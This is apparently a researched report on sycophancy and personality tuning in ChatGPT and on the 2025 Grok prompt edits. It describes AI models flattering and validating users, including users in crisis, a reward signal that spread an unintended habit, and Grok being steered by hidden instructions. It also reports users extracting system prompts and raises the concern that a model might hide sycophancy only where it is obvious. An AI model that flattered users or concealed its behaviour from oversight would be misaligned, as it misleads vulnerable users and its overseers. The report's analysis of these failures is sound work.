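Executives have been more open about usage metrics in general. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial because researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations and asked why usage should matter. The Journal's sources add that internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to daily user numbers, and that the company promoted these figures at staff meetings. One person who had worked on the model called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump.

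Lambert, by contrast, considers the update a training and evaluation error, not a deliberate attempt to increase engagement, and reports that people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories said retention was nowhere near their main concern. Both accounts could be true, since on Paleka's argument live tests can favor retention without anyone aiming for it.

Before release, staff also tried HH hands-on in what OpenAI calls a vibe check. The company and its employees give different accounts of the results. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off to the team and was too eager to keep conversations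 going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

These accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But the difference matters for judging the decision, because OpenAI overrode a correct diagnosis if the employees are right, and only a vague unease if its own account is complete.

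Either way, no measurement backed the objection. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch evaluation for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while a flattering model harms users who have no bad intentions. Lambert estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and argues that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

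The company had to weigh good offline results and a good A/B test against the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". A sycophancy score might have changed the outcome, as it did for Ash.

### What the prompt edit can explain

After the Sunday night edit, the OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found a fix. This suggested that the prompt had caused the flattery. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, asked whether anyone had captured both versions. A user known as Pliny had extracted them from ChatGPT.

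The earlier prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The replacement included instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt long before the flattery surged in late April. If so, it can't explain the surge on its own.

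The extracted texts are still useful evidence. A model can misquote its own instructions, but McLaughlin confirmed that the prompt had changed, and OpenAI disputed only what the phrase did, not that it was there. Comparing the texts therefore probably shows what OpenAI changed, but it can't show how much either version affected the model's behaviour.

McLaughlin's remark may also be partly right. An instruction to match the user's tone could be fairly harmless in one model and harmful in another that training has made prone to flattery. Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the training would require running the old and new weights with both the old and new prompts, then scoring the four combinations for sycophancy on the same conversations. OpenAI had everything needed for this comparison but has not published one.

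OpenAI has not published figures on how well the prompt edit worked. It said it made the edit to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly. The rollback began the next day, so outsiders had little time to observe the new prompt with the faulty weights. OpenAI also did not mention a live test of the new wording, and it appears to have made the edit on judgment, in response to complaints.

There are reasons to doubt that the new wording could have been a lasting solution. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a model instructed not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the same concern applies to how the model behaves while it has the instruction. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University also thought a full solution would require changes to how developers build and train models.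 Harari's later audit of a flattering GPT-4o chatbot supports both views. OpenAI used the prompt to reduce the flattery for a night or two while it restored the old weights.

### What the rollback restored

The rollback returned users to a late-March version, known internally as GG, which was less flattering than HH but still somewhat sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

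So GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't show that flattery caused the crises, and some doctors and OpenAI disagree about how much chatbots contribute to them. But HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain problems that continued through the spring and summer.

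Because of the complaints, OpenAI withdrew the version whose flattery people noticed and left a milder one in place. HH had won in tests on randomly chosen users, but the complaints came from the most vocal ones, and HH may still have been ahead on OpenAI's metrics when the company withdrew it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This may mean users would have tired of HH, but OpenAI has released no data showing whether they did.

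### The promises and what followed

In its April 29 statement, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, steer its training and system prompts away from sycophancy, let more users try models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. On May 2 it said it would treat behaviour problems, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to weight hands-on testing more heavily, include sycophancy evaluations in its launch process, improve its A/B tests and, in some cases, add an opt-in "alpha" phase. It said it would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

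OpenAI has kept the last promise unevenly, though its announcements did improve on some earlier ones. In August 2024, it introduced a GPT-4o update with the words "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. In May 2025, it announced even a small edit to the model's system instructions, which helped the model call the image generator when users wanted a picture. Its June 2025 entries for voice mode and the o3-pro model listed limitations. In January 2026, it announced a system prompt update that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

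However, the announcement of the January prompt change included neither the new wording nor any limitations, and entries for tone changes in February and March 2026 also listed no limitations. Without the wording, outsiders who want to compare versions still depend on extracted prompts.

Some changes also reached users before OpenAI announced them in the release notes. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI said it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The notes have no entry for the deployment. On January 10, 2026, the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the time at the extended setting, which users choose to get longer reasoning. OpenAI first mentioned these changes in the notes on February 4, more than three weeks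 later, when it restored the extended setting.

It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems now block launches, because a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release. The o4-mini case does show better monitoring after release. OpenAI meant the new version to improve the length of responses, but within a week automated tools detected a rise in content flags. As with Claude Code's word limit, a change aimed at length seems to have affected something else. The pre-launch checks had missed the problem or let it through.

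In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrasing such as "You'll never believe…". This habit resembles the eagerness to prolong conversations that the Model Behavior team had noticed in HH. It is much milder than the flattery of April 2025, but a version with it had passed the launch process almost a year after the promises. No alpha phase of the kind OpenAI had planned appears in the release notes to May 2026, though the company may have run one without announcing it there. OpenAI did deliver the choice of personalities, as presets.

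There is better evidence, from outside the company, that OpenAI changed its models as well as its procedures. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found significant improvement in its responses to simulated crises, but not in its responses to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

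Some users disliked the improvement because they found GPT-5 cold. Their complaints helped persuade Altman to restore the older GPT-4o, which many people valued for its warmth, for paying subscribers. Four months earlier, in April, complaints had helped remove a flattering version. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

The most contested part of OpenAI's conduct is its use of user feedback. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. But in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner,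 Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it.

This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since it never promised to stop training on feedback. A spokeswoman said that it balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. But OpenAI did promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which a target for daily users over less than three months does not measure. A version like HH would help meet that target, so preventing a similar release depends largely on whether OpenAI would block a version that fails the new sycophancy checks despite good usage results. OpenAI has not disclosed what score would block a launch.

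Government lawyers may obtain the missing records. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other things, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October, eight states sued the company, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. The allegations remain unproven. Internal test results could show how much HH raised the return rate and how much that influenced the decision to release it.

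## ChatGPT's personality presets and tone settings, 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it promised to let users choose among several personalities. It released the first four presets on August 7, together with a new default model, GPT-5. Users could stay with Default or pick Cynic (sarcastic and blunt), Robot (precise and emotionless), Listener (warm and laid-back) or Nerd (playful and curious). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the presets as an opt-in research preview and reports that all four met or exceeded the company's internal standard for avoiding sycophancy.

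### Complaints about the new default

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less, partly with examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much. On prompts written to elicit sycophancy, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. The company noted that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction, and within days many users complained that the new model was cold. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) later reported that people had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed.

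OpenAI quickly relented and put GPT-4o back in the model menu for all paying users on August 12, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. On August 15 it made GPT-5's default personality warmer because users had found the first version too reserved and professional. It did not say whether it had changed the prompt or the weights.

The added warmth consisted of small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI distinguished these from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. It reported no increase in sycophancy on the internal evaluations it had used for the original GPT-5. This was progress since April, but the definition is narrow. A chatbot can endorse a false belief in a plain, sincere tone, which an evaluation focused mainly on gushing praise would miss.

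### How a preset works

A preset changes the model's instructions but not its weights. OpenAI later published part of the system prompt for the Nerd preset, by then renamed Nerdy, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The prompt describes the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructs it to undercut pretension with playful language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

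OpenAI's help page on personalities compares the presets' answers to the same questions. In one example, someone read the user's message an hour ago and hasn't replied, and the user asks whether they are overthinking it. Under Efficient (the former Robot), ChatGPT replies that the user is "assuming intent from silence" and can't conclude anything without more data. Under Friendly (the former Listener), it says "Probably", adds that overthinking is no moral failing, suggests that the other person may have got busy, and advises leaving the matter alone for a while. Both replies treat an hour's silence as normal, but the Friendly one also tries to ease the user's worry.

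According to the help page, presets do not change ChatGPT's abilities, its safety rules, or the style of things it writes on request, such as code or emails. Saved memories and custom instructions can override presets. But presets affect more than tone. OpenAI describes Candid as pointing out risks and gaps, and Friendly as raising trade-offs and sometimes asking a clarifying question, so two people using different presets could get different warnings about the same business plan.

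The new names came with GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, when OpenAI also added Professional, Candid and Quirky. With Default, Cynical and Nerdy, this made eight styles. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) explains that the company designed the options around what it had learned about "how people naturally steer the model". OpenAI thus based the presets partly on requests that users had already been typing. On November 7, it had made changes to these settings apply immediately to all chats, including ones already under way.

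On December 19, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Users can turn each one up or down or leave it alone. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reporter who tried them for a weekend found the effect "instant".

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the controls with a request for job interview tips. With warmth turned up, the reply opens with "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practising out loud and curiosity about the team. With warmth turned down, the reply drops the encouragement and adds advice to research the company and confirm the logistics. OpenAI promises equally complete replies either way. The example shows how reassurance can take up space in a short answer, though one example can't show how the setting usually behaves.

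Eight styles and four controls with three positions each give 8 × 3⁴ = 648 combinations, not counting memory or custom instructions. OpenAI's August assurance about sycophancy covered four presets. Its announcements of the later presets and controls do not include a similar assurance.

### What a menu does to the loop

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (2025) that the company wanted to offer a choice of personalities because more than 800 million people used ChatGPT and one default clearly couldn't suit them all. OpenAI's user research had found that some people want very direct, neutral answers and others want empathy and conversation. Many prefer simple, guided choices to a large number of settings, while heavy users want finer control. What ChatGPT remembers also affects how people perceive its personality, because a relevant memory makes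 it seem attentive and a misplaced one makes it seem awkward.

Simo also found that most people want directness at some times and empathy at others, and that they want one assistant that adapts to the conversation, not several personas. A preset can't fully provide this, because it stays the same when the user moves from working on a spreadsheet to talking about a death. The research therefore seems to support a more adaptable default at least as strongly as it supports a choice of presets.

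In an ordinary prompt loop, the maker picks one style for everyone, but a menu lets users pick for themselves, so a style that only a minority likes can survive. How much this helps depends on how many people open the menu. Suppose 60% of users prefer a neutral chatbot and 40% a warm one. With only a neutral default, 40% of users get a style they like less. If one user in ten opens the menu and chooses well, that figure falls only to 36%.

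OpenAI has released little information about how many people choose each style. The best figure comes from *Where the goblins came from*, which reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. If the other six presets were each about as popular, Default would still account for more than 80%. The real shares could be quite different, but the default prompt probably matters far more than any preset.

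The menu also gives OpenAI new data on which styles people choose, how long they keep them and what they switch to. But people choose their own styles, whereas an A/B test would assign them at random. If people who choose Friendly come back more often, the cause could be its tone or the kind of person who picks it, the same ambiguity as with Ash's heavy users. To find out which, OpenAI would have to randomize the styles, or at least which style it suggests.

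A choice also shows what someone wants now, which may differ from what is good for them. Simo compared this to being able to edit a husband's traits, where making him always agree might be tempting but would be a bad idea. Simo described where to draw this line, and how to put long-term value ahead of short-term satisfaction, as one of the central debates inside OpenAI. The post did not say how the company measures long-term value.

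Readers who commented under the post wanted different things from ChatGPT. One described it as something like a friend, said it had strengthened their human relationships, and asked OpenAI not to be paternalistic. Another wanted tools to be consistent and preferred to get pushback from people.

When a user asks for a particular tone, ChatGPT can also offer to update their settings, a feature OpenAI introduced as an experiment in November 2025. This makes the settings easier to change, even for users who never look for the menu, but it could also make a temporary preference last. Someone who asks for gentler answers after a bad day and accepts the offer will get gentler answers in every chat until they change the setting back.

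Presets may reduce the complaints that keep the default in check. People who disliked the flattery of April 2025 could do little but object, but now they can switch to Efficient. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) dismisses the new model's warmth as phony, then tells readers "not to fear" and calls the personality setting the best feature OpenAI had added to ChatGPT that year. If the people most bothered by a warm default leave it, those who remain will complain less. If OpenAI also tests changes to the default only on people who use it, the test group will be more favorable to an even warmer version. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would be easy to miss.

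### The default keeps changing

Even with a menu of personality presets available, OpenAI announced nine changes to ChatGPT's default tone between August 2025 and June 2026, an average of one every 39 days.

| Date | Model | Announced change in tone | Where OpenAI made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and more familiar | Not stated |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer, more conversational | New model |
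| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, adapts better to context | System prompt |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded | Not stated |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less declarative phrasing | New model |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of replies | Not stated |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter, fewer follow-up questions and emojis | New model |
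| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, fewer bullet points | Not stated |
| June 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less templated, adapts when users push back | Not stated |

OpenAI mentions the system prompt only in the January entry. The February and May 28 updates also applied to the API, where developers write their own instructions, so OpenAI probably made them by changing the model's weights. It credited user feedback for several of the changes but reported no live test results in any of the entries.

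The changes did not all go in one direction. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later. It may have been correcting an overshoot, or refining two different aspects of tone. The June change is harder to assess. When users push back on an answer, the model is supposed to adapt instead of repeating its original approach. Adapting is an improvement if the user is right or has added a new constraint, but it is sycophantic if the user is wrong.

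In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that even subtle tone changes can set off a backlash, and that more personal answers could increase people's reliance on the chatbot. Later entries, through October 2026, concern the presets much less. In July, OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters, which gives them more room to write their own persona. The only preset it has removed is Nerdy, in March.

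GPT-4o remained available to paying users for six months after its return. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had liked the model's warmth and needed more time to move their creative work. It said this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI now considered the improved personality and the new controls good enough to replace GPT-4o, and it gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept access until April 3 in custom GPTs, chatbots that users configure themselves.

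OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had grown attached to the model. OpenAI justified the decision by saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of the 800 million people in Simo's post, it is about 800,000 people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since free users could not. Even so, the protest affected all users, because OpenAI shaped the default using feedback from the subset of paying customers who had asked for a warmer chatbot.

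The protest also suggests a preset can't fully replace a trained personality. Listener, which OpenAI described as warm, had been available since GPT-5's first day, yet some users still wanted GPT-4o back. Many of them may not have known about the menu, but people who had used GPT-4o for months may well have noticed the difference between its trained warmth and the warmth a prompt produced.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

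*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training a model to be warmer makes it less reliable and more sycophantic. The researchers' instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style required each reply to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and read as if written to a trusted friend. The reply also had to preserve every factual detail, stay close to the original length and avoid emojis.

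These restrictions make the result more worrying. If the warmer replies kept their facts, the models probably learned a general habit of supporting the user rather than false facts, and that habit then affected answers where support and accuracy conflict. Validating someone's feelings is close to validating the belief behind them, and a model may not learn to separate the two.

The finding applies most directly to changes in the weights, such as the warmer default of GPT-5.1. It is weaker evidence about presets and the warmth control, which change the instructions for a model that OpenAI has already trained to resist sycophancy. Those instructions might cause a smaller version of the same problem, or none. Researchers could test this fairly easily with the available settings by asking one model the same factual questions with warmth turned up and turned down, including some where the user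 states a false belief, and counting the errors.

OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-5.1 contains a small example of the risk. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5's reply is that most people "probably didn't think that". The reply from GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI presents as warmer and more empathetic, is "no, they didn't", followed by a claim that such moments make people more likable. The second reply is more comforting but also more certain, even though the model has no information about the people at the meeting. The same confidence would matter more if the user asked whether a lump was harmless or a partner was lying.

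### How the Nerdy preset reached the weights

Although a preset's instructions affect only the people who choose it, training a model to follow them can affect all users. OpenAI discovered this when its models began repeatedly mentioning goblins.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second investigation found the words concentrated among users of the Nerdy preset. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many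 mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The preset's request for playful language explained part of this, and reinforcement learning explained the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to follow the personality instructions, using a reward signal that favored a nerdy style. When staff compared outputs for the same task, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this signal tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

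OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit had spread, staff tracked the words during training both with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though they started lower without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the habit over to ordinary conversations. Later training could strengthen it, because the company reused some of the model's replies as fine-tuning examples, and many of these mentioned the creatures.

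A reward signal, not users, selected the goblins, and OpenAI has not reported any effect on retention or on people's choice of preset. The case shows that a preset can feed back into training, but not that popular presets do so. OpenAI has, however, described a deliberate version of this process for study mode, a tutoring feature it launched in July 2025. Study mode began as custom system instructions, and the company planned to learn what worked through iteration and user feedback, then train that behaviour into its main models.

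The goblins were also unusually easy to trace because anyone can count how often a word appears. If training for a warm preset also made the default personality slightly more likely to agree with users, there would be no keyword to count. OpenAI would need a sensitive sycophancy evaluation to notice the change, and a good deal of work to find its source.

OpenAI retired Nerdy on March 17, 2026 and moved its users to the default. In the release notes, it cited simpler options and better responses, and it published a full explanation six weeks later. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to avoid mentioning them,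 the same kind of fix it had used against flattery in April 2025. It also published a command that lets users remove the line.

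## Grok, February and May 2025: unapproved edits and published prompts

The AI company xAI says someone changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without the company's approval in February and May 2025, whereas OpenAI added its line about goblins to Codex deliberately. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by May 2025 it also owned the social network X, where people tag Grok in posts to settle arguments. Both edits concerned politics, and users called attention to the problem each time.

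### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, and Musk called it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Within days, users found that it named Donald Trump when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. The team added a prompt line to stop Grok commenting on such cases and promised a permanent fix once it knew the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

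Grok 3 had also been calling Musk the biggest source of misinformation. On the weekend of February 22, some users who asked about this with the "Think" setting on saw that the chain of thought, the working text the model produces before its answer, mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) describes reproducing this once. By Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again.

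Users also got Grok to output the wording. Jackson (2025) reports that one asked it to print all the instructions it followed when finding sources for the question. On February 23, an X user called Wyatt Walls posted the line from the part of the prompt that deals with search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (MacRumors, 2025).

The instruction did not always work. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title. The edit could keep Grok from using certain search results, but presumably not from using what it had learned in training.

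Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and chief engineer, confirmed the edit that Sunday. In a post quoted in Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), he wrote that an employee had made a change they thought would help "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had played no part and that the employee would keep their job.

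It is unclear how the line got past review. The Decoder reports that xAI missed it in a review before a larger update went live, which is hard to reconcile with an employee adding it without asking anyone. Perhaps the reviewers approved the update without reading every line. The employee may also have been following a precedent, since colleagues had just used a prompt line to suppress another embarrassing answer about Trump. The two edits worked in much the same way, and the main difference was that the team had agreed to the earlier one.

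xAI did not say when the employee made the change. Grok 3 had been out for less than a week, so the line can have affected that model for only a few days, and perhaps for much less. Babuschkin said xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and concluded that "the system is working as it should". That system relied on members of the public asking the right question and then asking Grok to explain itself.

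### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

The May edit concerned the conspiracy theory that white farmers in South Africa are victims of a genocide. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, note that South African police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups, and that most appear to be thefts. On May 13, Musk, who has often promoted the theory, shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The original poster said the crosses stood for murdered white farmers. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and Grok replied that the crosses represented farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

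At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt for Grok's replies on X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" regardless of the subject. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered correctly, then added a paragraph about South Africa. Another user asked for a message from Pope Leo XIV in the language of the video game Fortnite, and Grok also brought up South Africa in that reply.

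Many of these replies did not endorse the claim. The reply about HBO mentioned that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, then expressed scepticism about "both narratives". It presented a debunked claim as an open dispute, which is milder than endorsing it but still misleading.

Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A CNBC report republished by NBC DFW, *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025), dates the first complaints to Wednesday afternoon. CNBC got similar replies from several accounts, and by Thursday morning Grok's answers had changed. Even if the complaints began at noon Eastern time, the edit had already been live for almost six hours. xAI did not say when it restored the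 old prompt, so the episode lasted somewhere between six hours and a little over a day.

Someone also deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the person responsible had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to the statement reproduced by VentureBeat.

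The company did not name that person, publish the wording or explain how they got around the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company also did not say what happened to them. Gizmodo suspected Musk, whom Grok had just contradicted, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted to please him.

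The only available wording came from Grok's own output. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton University, got it to generate text labeled as its verbatim prompt. According to Futurism, this included an instruction to "accept the narrative" of white genocide as real when responding to queries. Such a line would explain the symptoms fairly well, because the model would process it along with every post, including those about baseball.

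But xAI did not confirm this text, so it is weaker evidence than the line users extracted in February, which Babuschkin confirmed. Grok was also citing users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it could have put together a plausible instruction from other people's guesses. On Thursday it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the theory.

### One person and every user

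Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also suspected the system prompt. According to Platformer, they said that editing it is how someone would change a bot's output very quickly, without caring what else the change did. Platformer contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's chatbot that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. To produce that behavior, Anthropic had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplify them. The person who edited Grok's prompt only had to write a sentence and save it, either with permission or by getting around the need for it.

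There is no sign that xAI compared either edited prompt with the old one on live users or looked at its effect on retention. The February employee acted on personal judgment, and the May editor's reasons are unknown. These cases show how easily a prompt can change without any test, but they provide no evidence about which prompts do well in A/B tests. Ash's prompts had to pass clinical review and two gates, whereas at xAI one person could add a line that went straight to everyone who used that version of Grok.

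Selection occurred only when xAI removed the edits, and it was crude because it depended on complaints. Complaints worked in May because the fault was absurd. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, users would have seen a slanted answer to a political question and might have taken it for the model's ordinary view. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, warns of this kind of mistake, in which people attribute the effects of a prompt choice to the model.

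The February edit was harder to notice than the May one because an answer that leaves out two names looks normal unless the reader expects them. Users caught it because Grok had been naming Musk and Trump shortly before, and because it disclosed the instruction. The investor Paul Graham, commenting on the May replies, said they looked like the result of a recent patch and that it would be really bad if the people who control widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly". A careful editor could do that with less conspicuous results than the May replies.

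### The three remedies

In its May statement, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review and comment on every change. It promised additional checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Mandatory review most directly addresses what went wrong, since xAI says one person acted alone in both incidents. Its value depends on who the reviewers are, because a colleague can stop an employee with a bad idea but is much less likely to stop an executive who can overrule or dismiss them. If Gizmodo's suspicion were correct, another reviewer might have made little difference.

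The monitoring team should mainly help catch unapproved edits sooner. The May edit went live in the middle of the night in California, hours before the public complaints that CNBC describes. Staff reading replies at 4 a.m. would probably have noticed that Grok was suddenly bringing up South Africa. The February edit would have been harder to spot because it changed the answers to only a narrow set of questions.

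Publishing Grok's prompts lets outsiders check them, provided that xAI publishes the prompts Grok actually uses, which came into doubt in July. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, welcomed the promise to publish but warned that it could turn out to be "transparency theater" and end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to keep a public history of prompt versions, disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to news or an executive's decision, and keep audit trails of outputs.

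### What the first published prompts contained

Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces four files that xAI published on May 16.

| Prompt | Use | Notable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Grok's own app and website | Give the shortest answer possible; never confirm having forgotten a memory |
| DeepSearch summarizer | Long answers based on repeated web searches | Hedge on controversial topics; be "diplomatic and empathetic to all sides" |
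| Explain button | Short explanations of posts on X | Challenge mainstream narratives "if necessary", but remain objective |
| Replies on X | Answers to users who tag Grok | Be "extremely skeptical"; do not defer blindly to mainstream authority or media |

Most of the text is practical. The chat prompt, for example, covers which subscriptions include which features and how users can delete a memory. But as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* emphasizes, the prompt for replies on X gives Grok an attitude towards authority and the media, and this will affect its answers on disputed subjects. The German technology site heise online therefore seems too generous in concluding that the prompts were essentially technical and showed no evidence of influence on content. The DeepSearch prompt gives Grok nearly the opposite attitude, so a user could get a diplomatic or a suspicious Grok depending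 on which feature they used.

On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that "mainstream" sources might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder suggests that Grok had received a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives and applied it where nobody intended. xAI has not said whether this reply was related to the May 14 edit. By May 21, Grok was again relying on mainstream academic sources about the Holocaust. If the published line about scepticism was still in the prompt by then, that line alone cannot have caused the earlier answer.

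The files also don't show all the text Grok receives. They are templates, and the chat prompt has a slot, "dynamic_prompt", that xAI's software can fill with more text. In the prompt for replies on X, Grok receives a finished analysis of the post and an instruction to write a reply of up to 750 characters, but none of the four files is labelled as the prompt that produces the analysis. Someone could change the replies by editing the text at that earlier stage, without touching the published file.

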